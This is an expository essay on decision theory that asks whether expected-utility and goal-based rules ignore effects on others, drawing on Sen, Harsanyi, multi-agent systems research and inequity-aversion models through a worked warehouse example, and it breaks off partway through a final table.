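# Representing effects on others in expected-utility and goal-based decision rules

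## Expected utility, goals and the others an action affects

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. An agent, in this literature, is anything that can weigh options and act on them, usually a person but sometimes a firm, a government or a computer program. Under the expected-utility rule, the agent takes the action whose possible results it values most highly on average, with each result weighted by its probability. Under the goal-based rule, which the computer scientist Allen Newell formulated in 1982, the agent takes an action that it knows will lead to one of its goals.

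Most actions also affect other people or agents, and neither expected-utility nor goal-based rules represent those effects separately. Economists, moral philosophers and designers of multi-agent systems (groups of programs or robots that work alongside one another) have all asked whether this is a defect and how to fix it. They rely on a few shared ideas, but the same words mean different things in different fields.

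### The expected-utility rule

Write p(o | a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) for the agent's utility, a number that stands for how much the agent values that outcome. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o),

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes. The agent should choose the action with the highest EU. Take a walker who puts a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0 and a walk with an umbrella at 7 in any weather. If she thinks rain 40% likely, going without is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so she takes the umbrella.

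Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, called expected utility the received theory of rational choice, at least within economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to achieve ends that reason itself does not supply. Sugden traces this idea to David Hume, who held that only a false belief or a poor choice of means could be unreasonable, not a desire in itself. The modern theory also requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, and Sugden doubts that Hume's view can justify this requirement.

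Utilities come from preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent these preferences, and such numbers are called *ordinal* utilities. Their averages can't be used to compare gambles. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But if only the order matters, we could replace 5 with 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average.

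Averaging needs *cardinal* utilities, in which the size of the gaps means something. The usual way to find them is to offer gambles. In the holiday example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4, while on a scale that puts them at 1 and 5, Bangkok must be 4. Both scales describe the traveller equally well, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by any positive number and adding any constant changes none of their choices, much like converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

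John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. She must be able to rank any two lotteries. If she prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. Whenever one option lies between a better and a worse, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as the middle one. Finally, mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, must not reverse their order. These conditions don't limit what the preferences are about, so a person who wants nothing except her neighbour's happiness can satisfy all of them.

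### Newell's goal-based rule

Newell wanted to predict what an intelligent system would do without knowing anything about how it works internally. His agent has a body that can act, knowledge, and goals, which are states of affairs it tries to bring about. Under his *principle of rationality*, which uses no probabilities or utilities, the agent selects an action when it knows that the action will achieve one of its goals.

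Here, "selects" means that the action joins a set of candidates. Under one of the further clauses Newell added, if two actions both lead to the goal, the agent selects both, because they are equally acceptable from the standpoint of the goal. Newell stated explicitly that the agent applies no hidden test of which is best. If the agent has several goals, another clause narrows the candidates to actions that serve all of them, so a standing goal of saving effort or money can break a tie.

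An agent's goals may conflict, and the agent may not know what its actions will do. Newell was willing to add expected-value calculations to the principle for uncertain cases, but he denied that any extension would make it single out an action in every case.

The two rules thus define success differently. In *On being responsible*, David, Sichman and Coelho (1999) compare two ways to score an agent in a multi-agent system, either by the benefits of its actions minus their costs or by the goals it attains. They prefer goals, partly because maximising utility takes a lot of computation and partly because goals are easier to state and to recognise in others. But goals are a coarser measure. An agent either reaches a goal or does not, so if two actions both reach it, the rule does not distinguish between them, even when they affect others differently, unless another goal covers the difference.

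### Payoff and utility

In everyday talk, "utility" often means personal advantage, which causes much confusion. An agent's *payoff*, written u, is what an outcome gives that agent before any concern for others is counted, such as money, time saved or land kept from burning. Its *utility*, written U, covers everything the agent cares about in the outcome. The two can be the same number for an agent who cares only about its own payoff and values it in proportion. A utility function that also depends on the payoffs or utilities of others is a *social utility function*.

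In game theory textbooks, a player's "payoff" is their utility, which already reflects everything the player cares about. In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) separates utility from what he calls the material consequences of play, and shows what goes wrong when an experimenter confuses the two. In his example, a small bargaining game, a proposer can either split a sum of money evenly or offer the responder 10% and keep 90%. The responder has to accept an even split but may refuse the 10%, in which case both players get nothing.

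If utility is just one's own money, the responder accepts the 10% because it is better than nothing, and the proposer, foreseeing this, offers no more. In many laboratory bargaining games of this type, however, proposers have offered a sizable share, and many responders have rejected small ones. Experimenters at first took such results as evidence against the game-theoretic prediction. Weibull objects that they had tested several assumptions at once, including that the responder would rather have 10% than see both players leave with nothing. They had measured how much money she received and assumed how she valued the outcomes. A responder who prefers that both players get nothing acts on her own preferences when she refuses.

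The distinction between a player's own material payoffs and that player's utilities is no longer controversial. Rau (2021), in *Nash equilibrium play in preference games*, treated it as well established and so asked participants for their preferences over pairs of payoffs before predicting their play. But the distinction weakens the link between theory and observation, because someone who knows all the payoffs still cannot predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do without also knowing what the maximiser cares about.

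### A warehouse with three agents

The rest of the argument uses an invented example. Agent A works in a warehouse and must empty a lorry by evening. Agents B and C have their own work in the same building. A can use only its own equipment, which is slow but good enough. It can borrow B's forklift for the day and finish early, which stops B's work and delays C a little. Or all three can share one forklift, which slows A down somewhat and helps B and C. In what follows, the numbers are payoffs, and each option leads to its result with certainty.

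| Option | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to its own equipment | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Borrow B's forklift | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Share one forklift | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |

With no uncertainty, expected utility equals utility. If A's utility is its own payoff, A borrows, because borrowing gives it 10 and the other options give it 6 or 5. Under the goal-based rule, all three options are acceptable because the lorry is empty by evening in each, so A has no reason to avoid the one that stops B's work. Sharing has the highest total payoff and borrowing the lowest. Compared with sharing, borrowing gives A 5 more, but B gets 7 less and C gets 2 less.

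Designers of artificial agents face the same structure. Hogg and Jennings's *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making* describes three simulated fire chiefs, each with two bulldozers. When a fire breaks out in one chief's area, that chief can use the bulldozers at hand or ask a colleague to lend one. An extra bulldozer would probably save land there, but it would leave the lender less able to fight a second fire if one starts. This example adds uncertainties that the warehouse lacks, because the colleague may refuse and the time spent asking is then lost.

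### What it takes to add payoffs across agents

Adding up the points in the last column of the table assumes that a point for A is worth the same as a point for B or C, and cardinal utility does not justify this. If the numbers were only utilities of the kind that the holiday lottery measures, we could double A's numbers and leave the others unchanged, and A would still make the same choices. The totals would become 20 for keeping, 23 for borrowing and 22 for sharing. Borrowing would now come first, although nothing about the warehouse or the agents in it had changed.

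An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that a gain to one agent is larger or smaller than a gain to another. Preferences alone are not enough to make this judgement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two travellers agree on every choice between holidays, including lotteries, but one finds Cardiff a dream come true while the other finds it merely the least bad option.

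Rules differ in how much comparison between people they need, and a plain sum needs only a common unit. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, state the exact condition: one may replace each person's utility τ with aᵢ + bτ, where the constant aᵢ can differ from person to person but the positive multiplier b must be the same for everyone. Adding 100 to all of B's numbers changes the totals to 114, 113 and 117 but keeps their order. The constant appears under every option, so it cancels out when gains are compared with losses, and nobody has to decide whether B is better off than A overall.

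Some other rules do need a common zero. A prioritarian rule gives more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is, for example by adding up the square roots of the payoffs. On the numbers in the table, sharing scores about 7.1, keeping 6.4 and borrowing 4.9. If 100 is again added to B's payoffs, borrowing ranks first with 14.9, ahead of sharing at 14.8 and keeping at 14.6, because B now appears so well off that its losses barely reduce the total. The ranking under such a rule therefore depends on where the scale starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a cruder head-count rule, which ranks options by how many people fall below zero and so needs a common zero but no common unit.

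It is hard to combine individual preferences acceptably without comparing utilities between people. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking. Such a rule should handle any combination of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent social ranking, respect unanimity, and compare two options only by how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet these conditions make one individual a dictator. Amartya Sen later showed that cardinal utilities do not help unless they can be compared between people. Acceptable rules exist once units, levels or zeros of utility are comparable.

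Whether the comparisons are defensible depends on what the numbers measure. Pleasure is hard to compare because each person feels only their own, while resources are much easier. For satisfied preferences, one approach sets each agent's least preferred option at 0 and its most preferred at 1. Applied to the three warehouse options, this gives sharing a total of 2, keeping about 1.3 and borrowing 1. Sharing still has the highest total, but C's two-point spread in the original table now counts as much as B's seven-point spread. Artificial agents pose less of a problem because their designer can choose a common measure. Hogg and Jennings score every fire chief by land lost and state that they assume the resulting utilities are comparable. The warehouse totals of 14, 13 and 17 depend on a similar stipulation that the payoffs share a unit.

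Even so, it remains open where the effects on B and C should enter A's decision, and how to add them up without counting a gain twice. The effects could go inside A's utility function, for instance through the weighted sum of everyone's utilities that the economist John Harsanyi proposed. Or they could have a separate rule, such as Jennings and Campos's principle of social rationality, under which an agent may select an action whose joint benefit exceeds its joint loss. Hogg and Jennings want the social part to be explicit, arguing that a single "amorphous utility function" conceals from a designer how and why an agent reaches its decisions. Double counting can arise if B is pleased when A does well and B's utility reflects that pleasure, because adding the two utilities then counts part of A's gain twice.

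## Do the standard rules ignore other people?

Behind the complaint that the expected-utility and goal-based rules ignore other people is a short argument:

1. A decision rule can respond only to its inputs.
2. Apart from the agent's beliefs about what each action will do, those inputs are the agent's own utilities or goals.
3. Actions affect other people.
4. Therefore, the rule ignores those effects.

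An agent's own utilities can be about other people, just as a critic's own opinion of a film is about the film. The conclusion that the standard rules ignore other people follows only with the further premise that an agent's utilities and goals never concern anyone else, which is not part of either rule.

### What the inputs can contain

A decision rule responds only to its inputs, but effects on other people can still influence the decision because the agent's utilities can depend on those effects. Similarly, a thermostat measures only a room's temperature, but it reacts to an open window because the window cools the room.

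In the formula for expected utility, U applies to outcomes, and the description of an outcome can include what happens to everyone. In the warehouse example, A's payoffs were 10 for borrowing, 6 for using its own equipment and 5 for sharing. Suppose A dislikes stopping a colleague's work as much as losing 5 points. Its utility from borrowing then falls to 5, so under the same expected-utility rule A now uses its own equipment instead of borrowing.

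Newell's rule can be adapted by giving A a second goal, that B's work continues. Borrowing no longer serves all of A's goals, so A rejects it. Using A's own equipment and sharing the forklift both remain acceptable, although sharing is better for B and C.

The complaint can still be true of a particular model. If a designer describes the outcomes only by when the lorry is empty, A's utilities cannot depend on what happens to B, but the decision rule does not require the designer to describe them that way.

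Actions usually affect others, but an agent can weigh only the effects it foresees. If A doesn't know that borrowing delays C, caring about C will not change A's choice. The simulated fire chiefs in Hogg and Jennings's *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (2001) face this problem because they do not know one another's utility functions. Each chief uses an approximation built from past dealings. Hogg and Jennings think an agent can examine the utilities of all its colleagues when there are tens of them, but that doing so for hundreds or thousands would usually take too much computation.

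### Where the assumption of selfishness came from

Neither rule requires selfishness, but economists have often added it themselves, which may be one reason the complaint is so common. *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) traces the habit to Francis Edgeworth, who declared in 1881 that the first principle of economics was that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth didn't believe this of people in general, and he called the typical person of his century an "impure egoist". But he thought the principle was close enough to the truth in war and trade.

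Later economists had another reason to keep the assumption of self-interest. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn wanted to know whether an economy of self-interested people, guided only by prices, could make orderly use of its resources. That question requires assuming self-interest, whether or not real people are like that. Sen also points out that people who are not universally benevolent are not necessarily egoists, because many act for their families, friends or social class.

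A definition can also make people seem selfish. Under the *revealed preference* approach, a person who chooses x when y was available counts as preferring x to y, and utility is a number that represents such preferences. Anyone whose choices are consistent then maximises their own utility. Sen observes that this is true of both a single-minded egoist and a "raving altruist".

This is the most general form of the reply to the complaint. Its drawback is that if every consistent person maximises their own utility, we can't infer whom someone cares about from the fact that they do so. Sen argues that the approach presumes too little, because we have evidence besides people's choices of what they want and what is good for them, and that it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise in which the person's own welfare was only one consideration.

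The approach has some content, because people can violate consistency. Someone who picks x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday seems to violate it. But their tastes may have changed overnight, or they may like variety, and Sen notes that these possibilities make consistency hard to test on everyday behaviour.

### A prisoner's dilemma with all concern included

The game theorist Ken Binmore has long argued that utilities can include any concern at all. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who can each stay silent or betray the other. In the general version, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are utilities, so they already include any concern for the other player. The row player's utility comes first.

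| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gives the row player 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, it gives 1 instead of 0. If the other cooperates with probability q, defecting has an expected utility of 1 + 4q and cooperating has 3q, so defecting is better for every q. The same holds for the column player. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

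According to Binmore, if the players cared more about each other, the utilities in the table would be different. Suppose the figures were payoffs rather than utilities, and each player's utility were the sum of the two payoffs (a simple social utility function). If the other player cooperated, cooperating would be worth 6 and defecting 5. If the other player defected, cooperating would be worth 5 and defecting 2. Both players would cooperate, but their utilities would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. When the utilities in the table already include all of a player's concern for the other, that concern gives no further reason not to defect. Binmore treats utilities as a summary of what a player would choose, so for him the recommendation to defect is close to a tautology.

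Some philosophers accept the payoff numbers but reject the standard rule's recommendation. Sugden describes an argument in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Sugden sees no logical contradiction in willing that everyone defect in prisoner's dilemmas. But if a player had to choose one rule for everybody, her own preferences would lead her to choose cooperation, and some Kantians take this as a reason to cooperate. She still prefers to defect within the game, so on this view it can be rational to do what one does not prefer. Team reasoning, in which players ask which combination of actions is best for the group, departs from the standard rule in the same way.

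### Sympathy and commitment

Sen's critique of self-interest in economics relies on a distinction between two kinds of concern for others, which he calls sympathy and commitment. A person's concern is *sympathy* when the welfare of others affects her own. Sen's example is someone who feels sick on learning that people are being tortured. If the knowledge does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is a *commitment*.

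The expected-utility rule can easily accommodate sympathy. Sen calls action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a person who is pleased by others' pleasure may increase her own utility by helping them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, adds that she can be pleased by their pleasure without helping them.

He also separates sympathy as a feeling from sympathy as a motive for action. If C repairs B's forklift and A is glad for B, A has the feeling but hasn't done anything. When A is deciding whether to repair the forklift, A doesn't yet know whether the repair will work. If the probability of success is p and seeing B better off would raise A's welfare by W, A's expected gain from sympathy is p × W, which A can weigh against the cost of the repair.

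Unlike sympathy, commitment can lead people to choose what they expect to be worse for themselves. A might expect to gain from borrowing B's forklift, even after counting every pleasant and unpleasant feeling, and still leave it alone because it thinks stopping B's work would be wrong. Acting on a commitment may also make a person happier, so Peacock distinguishes commitment from sympathy by the reason for the choice, not by how much welfare the person expects from it.

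In "Goals, Commitment, and Identity" (1985), Sen split the usual picture of self-interest into three assumptions and showed that they are independent:

- *Self-centred welfare*: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and the other features of her own life. Sympathy contradicts this.
- *Self-welfare goal*: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare. Someone who works for a cause at her own expense contradicts this.
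- *Self-goal choice*: she bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are.

A utility function can represent people who break either of the first two assumptions, because they still choose according to their own goals. Sen makes the more radical claim that commitment can also break self-goal choice, and he maintains it in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality?* (2005). He argues that living in a society gives people reasons to consider the goals of others, and that they can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish.

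Sen worries partly that economists expect too much from one preference ordering. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says they expect it to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe her actual choices. He says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

In the warehouse, borrowing serves A's interests best, followed by using its own equipment, then sharing. If A thinks the group's total payoff should decide, its moral ranking is the reverse. A might compromise by using its own equipment, which is second in both rankings. An ordering with that option at the top would describe A's choice correctly, but it would represent neither A's interests nor its moral view. *Rational Fools* therefore proposes *metarankings*, which are rankings of rankings. A could rank its moral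 ordering above its selfish one and still fail to follow it. The expected-utility rule uses only one ordering, so it can't represent this extra structure.

### Acting on goals that are not one's own

Sen's claim about self-goal choice sounds paradoxical. If A acts to further B's goal, it seems that A has made B's goal its own.

In *Construing Sen on commitment*, Pettit (2005) explains the paradox by attributing an unusual assumption to Sen. In the standard philosophical picture of action, people act on their desires in light of their beliefs. Pettit suggests that Sen thinks people in this picture can draw reasons only from standing goals, which fit together into a system. Acting on a commitment would then mean acting for a reason outside one's goals. But Pettit thinks the person Sen describes has just formed a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that gives priority to another person's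 good. If A leaves the forklift alone today out of regard for B, then letting B finish today's work has become one of A's goals. The expected-utility rule can handle this if A's utility function includes the new goal.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that a preference is a total ranking, which takes in everything the person thinks relevant to the choice, including commitments. If A leaves the forklift alone out of duty, then A prefers to leave it alone, all things considered. Hausman agrees with Sen that preference, choice and welfare are different things, but he thinks it is clearer to use one notion of preference and study the many factors that form it than to use several notions. On his account, A's top-ranked option may be bad for A, so a utility function that includes commitments doesn't measure A's welfare.

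The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen. In the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), he accepts that nobody can pursue another individual's goal without adopting it, but he argues that some goals are shared and cannot be reduced to individual goals. *Lending a Hand* (Schmid 2009) adds a case from everyday life. The economist Herbert Gintis couldn't work out how to open the door of a conference building, and a passer-by pressed the button for him and left without waiting for thanks.

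The usual explanation is that she had an "other-directed" desire to further his interests. Schmid agrees that such desires exist and explain much altruistic behaviour, but he doubts that quick, unthinking help requires them, because a desire about someone else's interests takes some deliberation. Perhaps she pressed the button simply because he wanted the door open. Schmid argues that the action would still be hers because she intended and controlled it, even though the explanation ends with his desire rather than hers. Schmid treats this as an open question and asks only that such explanations get the benefit of the doubt.

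Even if Schmid is right about what moved the passer-by, a utility function might still represent her behaviour, provided her choices are consistent and the function ranks pressing the button above walking past. Pettit and Hausman therefore have good answers to the charge that the expected-utility rule cannot accommodate commitment. Sen and Schmid have a better case against treating the rule as an account of how people think or why they help, because very different motives can produce the same ranking.

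### Benevolent and self-interested machines

Computer scientists reached the problem from the opposite direction, starting with agents that always helped one another. In the early 1980s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the field that grew into multi-agent systems, built groups of programs to solve problems together. David and colleagues write that a design team typically split a problem into parts, assigned the parts to different agents, and gave those agents goals that served the whole system. An agent did not need to weigh its own interests against the group's, because its designers had already aligned the two.

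Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) wrote in *Deals Among Rational Agents* that virtually all researchers in the field had assumed that agents' goals were identical or at least did not conflict. They named this the *benevolent agent assumption* and dropped it. Two automated secretaries arranging a meeting have to represent the wishes of different owners. Even robots building the same space station can come into conflict, for example when fuel runs low.

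Rosenschein and Genesereth gave their agents a way to make binding deals. Each agent lists the combinations of actions it would accept. If exactly one combination is on everyone's list, the agents must carry it out. If there are several, a fair arbiter picks one. If there are none, each agent makes the move it had planned to make without a deal.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each player lists mutual cooperation and the outcome in which it alone defects. Mutual cooperation is the only combination on both lists, so both players cooperate and get 3. Each has to consider what the other gets only because the other can refuse, and needs no further concern for the other.

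Deals of this kind protect agents whose consent is necessary, but they don't always produce the best result for the group. Suppose A needs B's permission to borrow the forklift. B refuses, since borrowing would take its payoff from 4 to 0. B and C would both like to share, but A would get only 5 from sharing and can get 6 with its own equipment. So A uses its own equipment, and the total payoff is 14 instead of the 17 from sharing. B could change this if it could give A some of the 3 points it would gain from sharing.

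Many later designers also gave agents separate interests, and built them to seek only their own benefit. In 2001, Hogg and Jennings described the dominant approach in agent design as maximising a "self-biased" utility function. They warned that such agents may get in each other's way, duplicate work and waste common resources. David and colleagues had similarly complained in 1999 that designers often ignored how one agent's plans affected the goals of the others. The complaint is accurate for these systems, because their designers wrote utility functions and goals that left out the other agents.

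Hogg and Jennings accept that a utility function can rest on altruistic motives. Drawing on the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, they object that decision theory and game theory don't explain why agents want what they want. Agents will make socially acceptable choices if their utility functions contain the right social information, but neither theory explains how to include that information or why anyone should.

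Whether this is a defect depends on what the theory is for. An economist can try to infer a person's utilities from her choices, and a follower of Hume doesn't expect a theory of rational choice to tell people what to want. But the builder of agent A has to write its utility function before A can choose. The builder must decide whether to count C's delay in addition to B's lost day, how much a point for B is worth relative to a point for A, and what A should assume when it doesn't know how its colleagues will fare. The expected-utility rule works with any answers, including ones that give B and C no weight.

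## Putting concern for others into the utility function

The simplest way for the builder to give B and C some weight is to make A's utility a weighted sum of payoffs. If w is the weight on A's own payoff, then

U = w × (A's payoff) + (1 − w) × (B's payoff + C's payoff).

At w = 1, A is selfish. At w = 1/2, a point counts the same whoever gets it, so A ranks the options by the group's total. In the warehouse, borrowing B's forklift is worth 10w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 7w. Sharing is worth 12 − 7w, and keeping to its own equipment is worth 8 − 2w. A therefore shares when w is below 9/14, about 0.64, and borrows when w is above it. A never keeps to its own equipment, because sharing is better than that when w is below 0.8 and borrowing is better when w is above 5/9.

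The effect of a given w depends on the rest of the formula. If the builder replaced the sum of B's and C's payoffs with their average, A would start borrowing at w = 9/19, about 0.47. An agent with w = 1/2 would therefore share under the sum but borrow under the average. As the group grows, the others' combined influence increases under a sum but stays fixed under an average.

Hogg and Jennings gave their simulated fire chiefs a function of the first kind, with one weight on the chief's own utility and another on the summed utilities of its colleagues. Their general formula allows a separate weight for each colleague, and a chief ignores the utility of any colleague whose weight is zero. They took the form from Harsanyi, who had argued that a moral ranking has to be a weighted sum.

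### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

By the 1950s, many economists had given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. Abram Bergson had proposed a more general social welfare function, whose mathematical form each person could choose to suit their own ethical judgments. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that a few premises about risk bring the sum back. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them in terms of what is better and worse:

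- Each individual has a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that individual, and it satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, by how good they are all things considered, satisfies the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this condition *ex ante Pareto*, because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

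Given these premises, we can choose utility functions that represent each individual's own ranking, such that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when its expected sum of these utilities is higher.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs only coin tosses. In the case of two agents, A and B, each agent's utility runs from 0 for its worst result to 1 for its best. W(a, b) is the moral utility of an outcome in which A has utility a and B has utility b, scaled so that W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1.

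Now compare two coin tosses. The first leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. A has an even chance of a and 0 in both, and B has an even chance of b and 0 in both. Since neither agent has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, ex ante Pareto makes them equally good overall. The moral ranking follows expected utility, so ½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b), and therefore

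W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

The next step uses the way in which lotteries define A's scale. Having utility a for certain is as good for A as a gamble that gives A its best result with probability a and its worst otherwise. If B has 0 throughout, ex ante Pareto again makes the two equally good overall, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1). Putting the pieces together,

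W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum, where each weight is the moral value of giving one agent its best result while the other has its worst. The terms are added because a moral ranking that obeys the expected-utility axioms follows the arithmetic of probability. The proof also assumes that any result for A can occur together with any result for B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but did not state it until 1992. They consider it harmless, since an ethical theory can cover situations that are merely possible.

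The theorem shows that the weights are positive but doesn't determine their values. An agent that puts 0.9 on its own payoff and 0.1 on everyone else's satisfies all the premises and still borrows the forklift. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle requires us to compare levels of well-being between people.

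The theorem also takes one set of individual rankings as given, so it allows the weights to change when someone's tastes change. Mongin (1994) proved a related result for rules that must apply to many possible sets of utility functions, and argued that it answers at least one of Sen's main objections to Harsanyi.

### Fairness and the toss of a coin

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with an equal claim to it, so that giving it to either patient would be equally good. A lottery between two equally good outcomes has the same expected moral utility as either of them, so on Harsanyi's premises the hospital has no reason to draw lots. Many people think drawing lots would be better, because it gives both patients a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson note that the economist Peter Diamond used an example of this kind against Harsanyi, in a 1967 comment titled *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic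 Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*.

Diamond objects to the second premise, in particular the axiom that mixing the same prize into two lotteries must not reverse or create a preference between them. If the two ways of giving away the kidney are equally good, this axiom implies that any mixture of them is equally good too.

One reply is that the example describes the outcomes in too little detail. "The first patient gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "the first patient gets the kidney because the surgeon picked them" are different outcomes, and only the second is unfair. If the moral utilities reflect this, expected utility favours the draw and no axiom fails. This also explains why the hospital should draw only once. If a draw were always better than giving the kidney directly, the hospital would have reason to toss the coin again after it had landed for the first patient.

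This seems to me a good answer to the kidney case, but it has a price.

If any feature of a procedure can count as part of the outcome, the axioms rule out very little, and we can no longer work out the moral ranking from a table of who gets what.

Egalitarians can object to a different premise, ex ante Pareto, at the first step of the proof. If a and b are both 1, the first toss gives both agents their best result or both their worst, while the second always gives one agent everything and the other nothing. Ex ante Pareto implies that the tosses are equally good, since each agent has the same chances in both. Someone who thinks equality is valuable in itself will prefer the first toss, and Greaves accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

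The premise is also less attractive when people disagree about the facts. Two people may both favour a plan only because one expects rain and the other expects sunshine, and it is doubtful that such agreement should bind anyone else. Mongin and Pivato (2016) stress the related difficulty that Harsanyi's result extends badly to Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, in which people have their own probabilities and which most economists treat as standard.

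### Whether utility measures well-being

Sen raised an objection that holds even if all of Harsanyi's premises are true, and the economist John Weymark later made it precise. Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers that represent how someone ranks lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Sen and Weymark see no reason to think these are the same quantity.

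The difference can change A's choice. Suppose the warehouse payoffs measure well-being, but each agent's utility is the square of its payoff, so all three like to gamble. An even chance of 10 or 0 then has an expected utility of 50 for them, more than the 36 from a certain 6. With equal weights, the sum of utilities is 68 for keeping, 109 for borrowing and 99 for sharing. Harsanyi's premises all hold and the moral ranking is impartial, yet by that ranking A should borrow, which gives the lowest total well-being of the three options.

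If utility is instead the square root of well-being, the agents avoid gambles, and the sum gives priority to the worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that the theorem links the right attitude to risk with the right attitude to inequality. It leads to utilitarianism only if utility rises linearly with well-being.

One could close the gap with Bernoulli's hypothesis, under which a prospect is better for a person exactly when it gives more expected well-being. The philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight, because it makes a guaranteed good life no better than a gamble with equal chances of a life twice as good and a life worth nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk support the hypothesis indirectly. They argue that, given impartiality, Harsanyi's premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality is the least arbitrary choice. This argument will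 not persuade someone who sees the required agreement as a reason to doubt the premises.

Greaves denies that there is a gap to close. On her view, "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory, much as "twice the size" of a box could refer to its length, the area of a side or its volume. Harsanyi chose one way of making the word exact and then showed that well-being in this sense adds up across people. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse, who base their defences on measurement, had identified a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds their proposal normatively inadequate. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) think that the literature has given Sen's critique too little formal analysis. They add assumptions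 to the theorem until its conclusion has a utilitarian reading.

Whoever is right in the dispute about the word, the builder of agent A still has to decide whether the tenth hour lost matters as much as the first when the payoffs are hours of work, and likewise for hectares of land. Harsanyi's theorem does not settle this.

### Aversion to inequality

A weighted sum of payoffs doesn't depend on how B and C divide what they get. It also never gives another person's payoff a negative weight, which doesn't fit laboratory behaviour. In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. Dictators typically give away about 20% (Fehr and Charness 2024, *Social Preferences*), which suggests that they value the recipient's payoff. In the *ultimatum game*, the kind of bargaining game that Weibull discussed, many people refuse low offers, which costs them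 money and costs the proposer more. Neither general kindness nor general spite explains both results.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a function in 1999 that does. With n players and payoffs u, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = uᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(uⱼ − uᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(uᵢ − uⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other players. The parameter α measures dislike of being behind, or envy, and β measures dislike of being ahead, or guilt. Take an ultimatum player with an envy of 0.8 who gets an offer of 10%. She would be 80 percentage points behind, so accepting is worth 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.54, and she refuses. She accepts any offer above about 31%.

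A now has the same envy of 0.8 and a guilt of 0.7. If it keeps to its own equipment, it is 2 points ahead of both B and C, so its utility is 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 4.6. If it borrows, it is ahead by 10 and 7, an average of 8.5, and its utility is 10 − 0.7 × 8.5 = 4.05. If it shares, it is level with C and 2 behind B, an average of 1, and its utility is 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 4.2.

| Option | A's own payoff | Total payoff | Inequity aversion |
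|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to its own equipment | 6 | 14 | **4.6** |
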